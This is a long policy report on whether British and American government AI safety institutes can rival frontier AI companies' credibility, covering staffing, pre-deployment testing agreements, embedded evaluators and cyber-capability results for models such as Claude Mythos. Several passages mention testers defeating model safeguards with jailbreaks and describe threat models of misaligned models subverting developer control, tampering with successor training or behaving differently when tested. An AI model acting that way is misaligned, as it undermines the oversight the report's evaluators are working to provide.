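# Can Government AI Safety Institutes Match Frontier AI Companies' Technical Credibility with Policymakers?

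## Why do AI companies carry authority with policymakers, and why did Britain hire its own experts?

Frontier AI companies, also called frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI safety institutes are government bodies that study these models and test them to the extent the companies allow. Britain founded the first in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In this report, "the British institute" refers to all three stages. The American centre, in the US Commerce Department, also began as an AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)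 in autumn 2026.

Companies and institutes both tell ministers and legislators what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, and they dispute whose judgement should count. Technical credibility here means policymakers' willingness to rely on a body's technical judgement. The companies start with an advantage because they know things about their own models that governments learn later or not at all. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, described "large insight gaps" between industry, governments, academia and the public.

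Britain responded by building state capacity, which is a government's ability to do a job with its own people, money and equipment. The job here is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a company uses to try to stop harmful use. An evaluation is most informative to a government when an outside body runs it before the company releases the model, which is called pre-deployment testing. To get access for this testing, the British institute relies on voluntary agreements, which a company can enter, renegotiate or leave without breaking a law.

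### The companies' claim

A company that trains a model is the first to find out what the model can do. It also employs many of the few people who can interpret the results, and after release it holds the records of how customers use the model. A minister who wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid would naturally ask the company that trained it.

Anton Leicht wrote *Anthropic Against Itself* after Anthropic reported in November 2025 on a cyber-espionage campaign that had used its coding tool. He argued that a frontier company is one of very few actors who can credibly call a "warning shot", which means telling the public that a small harm or near miss came from AI and might have been much worse. Tracing a cyber or biological attack back to AI is hard without usage records, and the company has them. It also sells the product, so it has some reason to avoid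 false alarms, and its warnings are more credible because they go against its own interest. Leicht expected the argument to get stronger as companies keep their most capable models for internal use, where outsiders can't examine them. But he thought a company that falls behind the frontier would lose this standing.

This claim about policy is separate from the claim that safety research requires large models. Anthropic made the research claim in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explains why a company worried about AI builds it anyway. The essay argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how safety properties change as models grow. It also gave a reason that concerns policy: if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody must produce compelling evidence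 of it, and only work on large models can supply that evidence. In the worst case, Anthropic saw its role as being to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act.

Even if all of this is true, it shows only that the researchers need to work with the model closely and early, not that they must belong to the company that trained it. A public laboratory with good enough access would satisfy all of Anthropic's reasons, and Anthropic planned to let an independent outside organisation evaluate its models. The essay barely explains how research would lead to influence. In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak complained that it discussed neither anyone's incentives nor how the company would relate to governments.

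Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy team, gave a better account of that step in the essay's discussion thread, where a colleague posted his reply to a reader's question. Clark wrote that the team tried to give policymakers impartial, technically informed advice, including points unfavourable to Anthropic. When he demonstrated the company's model, Claude, he also broke its safeguards to show his audience how loose they were. He said the team did this because the company was well placed to inform policymakers, and because policymakers would later give more weight to labs that had "showed up" before it was strategic to do so.

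Much of the influence Clark described comes from showing up, taking every meeting regardless of the visitor's rank, and being candid about bad news. Civil servants can do all of that, and they work closer to the minister. Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, also urged governments in 2023 to measure and monitor AI systems themselves, which would reduce his own company's advantage.

Leicht thought Anthropic further weakened its credibility by campaigning for particular laws, such as California's SB-53, which requires more transparency from frontier developers. Opponents who know that the company wants regulation will discount its alarming findings, which tempts it to publish more alarming ones. He tentatively concluded that Anthropic could not remain both a credible source of information and an active participant in politics, at least under the Trump administration. He wanted it to choose providing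 information, because "there's really no one else who can do this". Two years earlier, Hogarth had set out to build that ability within the British government.

### Hogarth's reply

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report on 7 September 2023. In it, Hogarth disputed a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had said in May, when discussing the difficulty of the technology, that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth answered that this could not be true if society was to cope with the pace of progress. He was arguing that government needed experts, and Schmidt was nearly right about how few it had. When Hogarth arrived in June, the science department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate in April to take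 the job.

Hogarth wrote that if the government relied on the companies to assess the technology, they would be "marking their own homework", so a neutral third party had to develop the tests. According to the founding paper of November 2023, most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also argued that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This seems the strongest argument in the British case, because it doesn't depend on the government catching up with the companies. A test for dangerous capabilities requires the companies' knowledge of their models as well as knowledge about weapons and attackers that intelligence agencies have and no company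 does.

The Taskforce was to be a "start-up inside government". Hogarth promised to hire as fast as a new company and to give researchers the same resources for safety work that they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. The data science team at 10 Downing Street would help provide computing, and the companies had already promised the Prime Minister access to their models. For what it lacked, the Taskforce relied on partners, including at first ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release, and the security firm Trail of Bits. By the end of October it had 11 partners.

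### People, pay and computers

Hogarth used an unusual measure of the research team's expertise: its total years of frontier AI experience. The total rose from Rajkumar's three years in June 2023 to more than 50 in 11 weeks. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at 150 in its second progress report, of 30 October. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, the third report in the series, called it the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator) and gave 168 years. He also reported a headcount of 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. In May 2024, the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) dropped the measure and gave only a headcount of more than 30 technical researchers.

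Total years of experience was a reasonable measure for a body starting from nothing. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged about seven years each, which made them a senior team in so young a field. But the measure is crude, because it treats ten beginners with a year each the same as one veteran with ten years. The total also rises by 23 every year if the same 23 people stay. It leaves out the chemists, biologists and intelligence officers on whom national-security testing depends. It also ignores how recent the experience is, so a researcher who left OpenAI in 2023 still counts in full, even if she has never seen how OpenAI trains its current models. This last flaw matters most for assessing the companies' informational advantage, which is largely about what happened in the past few months.

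The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding each financial year. The Taskforce began with £100 million, and the founding paper promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as it was needed. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That sum may well cover several years.

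Recruitment was difficult despite the rising totals. The Taskforce said its hardest challenge so far had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay in the field had "ballooned", and leading AI organisations also offered prestige and the chance to learn. In its second report, the Taskforce conceded that it couldn't compete on compensation but said it could "compete on mission".

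Pay at the AI Security Institute is still a compromise. Its *Misuse Red Team* job advertisement, which closes on 30 September 2026, lists most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395, which seems designed to pay specialists nearly double what their grade would earn. The employer's generous 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary. An allowance can narrow the pay gap with the companies, but it cannot provide the learning that comes from working where people train the largest models, which the Taskforce listed alongside money.

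Still, the mission drew some well-known people. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, joined as a research director, as did two Oxford professors, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield. Hogarth cited all four in February 2024 to attract applicants. Keeping them has been harder. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute's careers page listed Irving as former chief scientist and Gal as former research director. Leung, who had become chief technology officer, gave up that full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Researchers change jobs often, and the institute has far more staff to fall back on than it had in 2024. But a government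 that relies on its mission to compete for staff has to persuade someone new each time somebody leaves.

Hogarth also set out to match the companies' computing resources. The second report described a "compute divide" between industry and both universities and the public sector. To narrow it, the Taskforce helped launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The institute now has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but it shares those machines with other researchers, so the figure doesn't measure its own budget. It does not train frontier models on them. Testing a model takes much less computing than making one, and the shortage of people has probably mattered more for the institute's work than the shortage of chips.

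### An adviser without powers

Under its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator and does not determine government regulation. Its evaluations do not certify any system as "safe", and it is not responsible for a company's decision to release a model. The department also admitted that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to show that safeguards work, and that the institute's research would depend on access to the companies' systems.

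Those limits have held. Asked in Parliament in October 2025 whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The tone had shifted a little by August 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that he would look at regulation to force testing before release if it proved useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

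The institute depends on its credibility more than a regulator does, because companies obey a regulator even when they think it is wrong, but anyone can ignore an adviser. A company risks less by opening its models to a body that cannot block a release, but that body also has little to bargain with if the company changes its mind.

### Do the experts bring the companies' outlook with them?

One objection to hiring from the companies is that people who trained at OpenAI or DeepMind may share those firms' ideas of which risks matter and which remedies are realistic, and may hope to go back. The founding paper went further than hiring and planned for secondments, in which a company's employee works at the institute for a time and then returns. The heads of the companies were comfortable with the new body, and Hogarth's third report included praise from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam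 Altman of OpenAI.

The Taskforce addressed this concern through its appointment rules and its advisory board. Every appointment had to comply with the department's conflict-of-interest policy, and at the end of each term the standard business appointment rules would apply, which govern what officials do after they leave. The advisory board was meant to bring in other perspectives. Three of its first seven members came from national security, including the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. One was a general practitioner, Helen Stokes-Lampard. Two were AI researchers, the university scientist Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI. The seventh, Matt Clifford, had co-founded a company that backs start-ups.

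These safeguards partly answer the objection that staff hired from AI companies may share the companies' outlook. Conflict-of-interest rules cover shares and job offers, and the security officials on the advisory board have no reason to see the world as a software company does. But the rules can't prevent a shared outlook, and the board can only advise. The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a government that refused to hire anyone with company experience would return to the problem Schmidt described, with nobody able to tell a sound safety claim from a weak one. A former insider may be the person best able to spot what a company has left out. The institute's dependence on the companies for access looks like the more serious threat to its independence, and it would remain even if none of the staff had worked for them.

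### Four tests of credibility

Technical credibility thus has four parts, and a body can have some without the others. Competence is the ability to design a test, run it and interpret the result as well as a company's own staff could. Access means getting the model early enough, and with enough freedom to probe it, to learn something the company has not already disclosed. Independence is the ability to reach and publish a conclusion that a company, or the body's own government, dislikes. Being heard means that policymakers ask for the body's judgement and consider it when they decide. Frontier companies do very well on competence and access but badly on independence. An outspoken professor may have independence but little of the other three.

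The British institute has answered Schmidt on competence, at least as far as hiring can, and it also has the prime minister's attention. On 29 November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to him in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They said that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that current safety methods had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham read passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee, and the MP Liam Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

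Parliament has found it harder to get access to the institute. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete to complain that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. Until the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public survey of its results, it had shared its findings mainly within government and with the companies whose models it tests.

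## What do testing agreements let governments see, and what stays with the companies?

### From a spoken promise to signed agreements

The British institute hired people who could test a frontier model, but only the companies could give them access to one before release. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, first secured a promise of access in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met him in Downing Street and agreed to let British officials test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June, Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. No further terms were made public, and a company that changed its mind would have risked only embarrassment.

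British officials had negotiated the wording but not the technical details, such as whose computers the tests would run on and whether Britain would get the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. The government asked for the weights, but the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then want it too. Britain dropped the request once it became clear that its tests would work through a chat interface. Officials also worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves.

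At the Bletchley Park summit, ten countries, the European Union and the leading AI companies agreed that developers and governments should assess new models before and after deployment. The UK government's *Safety Testing*, published in full on 2 November 2023, records this agreement and their "shared ambition" to work together on testing. The statement sets no date, no level of access and no penalty for a company that declines. It also gives governments a role in external testing of models "developed within their countries". For most of the companies present, this gave the US government a stronger claim than the UK government to a testing role, although countries where a model is only deployed kept their own security responsibilities.

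By spring 2024, Britain's promise of pre-deployment testing looked doubtful. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the British institute before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without first giving the institute a chance to test it. Jack Clark of Anthropic called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that his company's main relationship was with the American institute.

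The British AI Security Institute's secrecy made the report hard to judge. The first results it published came from models that were already public, as it noted at the time. But TIME later learned that the institute had also tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release, without announcing it. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch. Anthropic also gave the institute access, though late. By June 2024 the institute had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to company documentation quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Stein-Perlman, 2024).

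The American centre made more formal arrangements, signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their models before release. Britain could hope to benefit, because the two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, as UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements, which cover evaluation before and after release, as well as related research. The Commerce Department had renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased", MeriTalk reported.

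Only summaries of the 2024 and 2026 agreements appear to be public, so outsiders can't check when access begins, who decides what to publish, or what the renegotiation changed. Companies can still decline, but a refusal would stand out more than in 2023 because five leading American developers have now signed. Meta, which took part at Bletchley, was not among them as of May 2026.

### Two joint tests in 2024

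The British and American institutes jointly tested two models in late 2024, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They gave each company their findings before the model's release. They published unusually full accounts of both tests, four weeks after Sonnet's release and about two weeks after o1's.

The institutes described the time allowed only as a "limited period", and much of it must have gone into making the tests work. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called, said that staff first ran trial versions on a set of practice tasks and looked for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then corrected the prompts and the test environment, ran the full set and reviewed the results. With o1, staff still found faults after the full run, so they made more repairs and ran everything again.

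Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, meaning that it could use software tools to work towards a goal. The testers' program sent the model a description of the task, converted its reply into a command, ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This repeated until the model finished or reached its step limit. Testers using this method only need to send text to the model and read its replies, so they don't need the weights or any knowledge of how the company trained the model.

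Both tests covered biology, cyber-attack skills, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered safeguards. The main scores come from two summaries by NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre: *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Only o1's score on the British cyber tasks comes from the fuller technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which gives 46% where the summary gives 36%.

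| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" level cyber tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

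The clearest advance was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no comparison model had solved. In biology, Sonnet did worse than human experts on most of the American multiple-choice questions, but with software tools it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Britain withheld its biology results both times. Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards. The Americans did so in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British testers, who also used private jailbreaks, did so routinely.

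Most of the differences in the table are too small to rank the models. On the public cyber challenges, scores of 32.5% and 35% mean that the models solved 13 and 14 of the 40 challenges, and the standard error on each score is about seven percentage points. The testers had also tuned their agent software for Sonnet, which could make other models look worse. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, so a better-adjusted version might have scored higher. The testers spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected users to discover techniques the testing had missed. For these reasons, they called the findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release.

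OpenAI made little public use of the work. Its *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, mentions that the two institutes had run tests but states that the results were "not included in this report".

### What testers gain and what they lack

Early access lets a government learn about a dangerous ability while the company can still change or delay the model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final candidates. OpenAI named both government institutes among the bodies it worked with.

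Testers may also get a model with weaker safeguards than the public version will have. The version of o1 that the institutes examined lacked some of the protections planned for release. Weaker safeguards help testers see what a user could extract if the safeguards failed, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it.

A government institute can also compare different companies' models before release, which no company can do. It can call on other parts of government for help. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency helped the American testers with o1's cyber evaluation, and health and homeland security officials helped with the biology evaluation.

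The best-documented gap is in information about training. Companies do not tell the British institute's researchers how they train and create the top models, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The companies also refused to hand over model weights in 2023. Without weights, testers can study a model's answers but can't examine the network that produces them.

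Other gaps are inferred from what the companies and governments leave out. Stein-Perlman concluded that Britain got only shallow access to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because he thought Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. His guess is plausible, but companies also have good reasons not to disclose security arrangements. The public summaries of the American agreements don't mention any government right to see how a company uses its models internally or when it plans to release them. That suggests governments usually lack this information, but the unpublished texts might grant access to some of it.

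Governments have partial access to unreleased models. The American centre has tested some, and the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. But the company chooses which models to show, and a government may not know that a stronger one exists.

This matters because some risks arise long before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the private evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could do serious damage while the company is using it internally. It might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Detecting this depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model doesn't examine. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

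### Private evaluators go further inside

In 2026, non-profit and commercial evaluators got access that no government institute is publicly known to have. The non-profit METR ran a trial assessment in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let it test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers.

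Anthropic went further in October, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive information but cannot veto METR's reports.

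Companies have substantial power to redact what outside evaluators publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. Policymakers reading the report therefore have to take much of the reasoning behind those conclusions on trust.

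OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the company's control. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

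Under the strict publication rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that these terms fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge.

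Even so, both arrangements extend to training and internal use, which the British institute's access does not. None of the evaluators the two companies named is a government body. A minister could learn something from the evaluators' published reports, but the companies decide how much confidential evidence those reports include.

### The cryptography disclosure

A case from December 2026 shows the effect of the companies' head start. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies "have disclosed discoveries" affecting some of the cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased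 models. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

The NSA employs specialists in this subject, but the government had to be told about the discoveries because the companies had the models and ran the tests. Once informed, the government could make its own assessment. In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while the companies stressed that they posed no immediate threat to the public.

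The case makes the companies more credible as sources, since two competitors both reported a serious problem. But they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't judge how quickly they reported it. The joint statement doesn't mention the American centre or any legal duty to report. On the public evidence, the government learned of the weaknesses because the companies looked for them and chose to report them.

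### Would a tester who needs goodwill soften its findings?

A tester that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR cannot restrain Anthropic, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has and because the two organisations' staff have close social ties. Banks can't dismiss the supervisors that regulators place in them, so Amodei's earlier comparison of embedded evaluators to those supervisors is weak on this point.

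The British institute has the same problem. TIME reported that after the dispute over weights, officials decided it was more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to press them and risk losing the access they had. The government also hoped that the companies would invest in Britain.

Testers show little sign of having softened their published findings. The institutes reported in 2024 that they could routinely defeat Sonnet's safeguards, and by May 2026 the British institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The New York Times. METR has also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

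An institute could also soften its findings by omitting some, and this is harder to rule out. The British institute often keeps its results private, along with whether companies acted on them, and cites security and intellectual property. Those reasons are sound when a result would help someone build a weapon. But withholding results can also spare a company embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which has happened.

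Companies do have reasons to keep working with the testers. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us." A company that withdrew would lose that help and the tests informed by national security knowledge, which CEPA, a think tank, considered a strength of the institutes. Its competitors would keep both. Because an institute tests several companies, it can also tell a minister when one has weaker safeguards than the rest. It would have to make such comparisons carefully, since in 2024 the differences were small and the test conditions were uneven.

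Once the public can use a model, an institute can test it even if the company refuses access. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement. A company that shuts out a critical tester before release therefore usually only delays the criticism. But if the company keeps the model for itself, an institute can't test it unless the company grants access.

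### How much of the informational advantage is left?

The companies' advantage has shrunk most for models close to release. Two governments have now repeatedly tested such models themselves for dangerous abilities. On biological weapons or cyber-attacks, official testers may learn something the company doesn't know. But the company still sees the model first and decides how long the testers get with it.

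The companies' advantage has shrunk much less for training and internal use. It will matter more if companies keep their best models in-house, as Leicht expected. A pre-release test can show whether a model helps a novice attack a network, but not how much the model is already speeding up its maker's research. METR needed extensive non-public data from Anthropic to investigate that question. To investigate it themselves, governments would need a similar invitation from the companies or a law requiring access.

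## How good is the British institute's testing, and who has acted on it?

The published results of Britain's AI Security Institute are better evidence of its competence than its hiring figures. The largest collection, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier systems. On "apprentice-level" cyber tasks, which suit a person with less than a year's experience, the models' success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require ten years' experience.

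A model's score means little without a human score for comparison, so the institute set its biology and chemistry questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. They averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The institute also asked two groups of non-experts to plan a difficult virology experiment, one using frontier models and the other using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high in the group using models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). To check its marking scheme, the institute had some AI-written plans tested in a laboratory.

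Outsiders can't repeat much of this testing, because the institute keeps the details of its riskiest tasks secret to prevent misuse. The institute also did not intend the report to compare particular models or developers. It found that, of two models released six months apart, one had safeguards that took experts 40 times as much effort to break, which suggests that companies can do much better when they try. A minister who wanted to know which companies are not trying would have to ask the institute privately.

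### The Mythos test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing what it could do to the world's computer networks. According to the law firm CMS (2026), the company disclosed that Mythos had turned up thousands of serious security flaws, and that none of the major browsers or operating systems was free of them. The New York Times reported that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

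The institute ran two kinds of test on Mythos. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a narrow skill, but a real attack strings dozens of steps together. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human would take 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

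Ten attempts is a small sample. Mythos took over the network in 3 of them, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 60% for its success rate, using Wilson's method, a standard formula for estimating a rate from few trials. But one genuine success is enough to show that a model can take over this network, and no earlier model had done so.

The wide interval is also less troubling because each attempt costs little. Staff at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, estimated in the bulletin *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) that a full attack with Mythos would cost $5,000 to $10,000. At success rates between 11% and 60%, an attacker who kept trying would pay an average of roughly $8,000 to $90,000 per success, and an organised criminal group could afford even the top figure.

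That sum assumes that a failed attempt costs only money. That was true in the simulation, because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### What did the test add to Anthropic's announcement?

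Anthropic chose when the public would hear about Mythos. The institute later described its April work as pre-deployment testing, so some officials may have known the results before 7 April, but the public heard from the company first. Anthropic's own safety report on the model also included a chapter on cyber capabilities.

The institute had put models from Anthropic and OpenAI through the same exercises for years, so it could say, independently of Anthropic, how far ahead Mythos was. It also told policymakers what the results didn't prove, which was useful when some sceptics were accusing Anthropic of exaggerating and some newspapers were predicting catastrophe.

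The institute did not, however, report any check on Anthropic's most alarming claim, that Mythos had found thousands of flaws in real software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners had also begun spending far more on looking for them. Epoch AI's index of about 15 benchmarks includes the institute's own tests, so it is only partly independent support.

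Epoch AI also distinguished an early version of Mythos from the stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. The institute got a newer version after its first post and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* on 13 May. Epoch AI treats this newer version as the one the partners had. If that is right, the figures that ministers quoted in April came from a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were already using.

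| Model | "The Last Ones" completed | 95% interval | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | None |

"Cooling Tower" is a second simulated network, built around industrial control systems. The newer version succeeded there, which is some evidence that it was stronger. Its lead on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models with success rates near 50% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

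The ranking on expert-level exercises is just as uncertain. Aldasoro and colleagues, who also relied on the institute's tests, gave Mythos 68.6% instead of 73% and put GPT-5.5 ahead with 71.4%. They didn't explain the discrepancy. Which model led makes no practical difference, but OpenAI had caught up within weeks, which limited what Anthropic could achieve by restricting Mythos.

### How far can the institute trust its own numbers?

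The institute sums up progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The newer figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months. But only six of the institute's tasks took a human eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the test suite had become too easy for the most capable models.

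It would have been easier still if the institute hadn't limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The cap keeps scores comparable over time but understates what models can do. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the best models had a time horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May, so the second figure is an extrapolation unless the institute had since added longer tasks.

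Newer models gained more from a bigger token budget than older ones did, so the cap also made progress look slower. Over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens. No model completed the simulation "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million, so a government that had run it with 10 million would have reported that no AI could take over the network.

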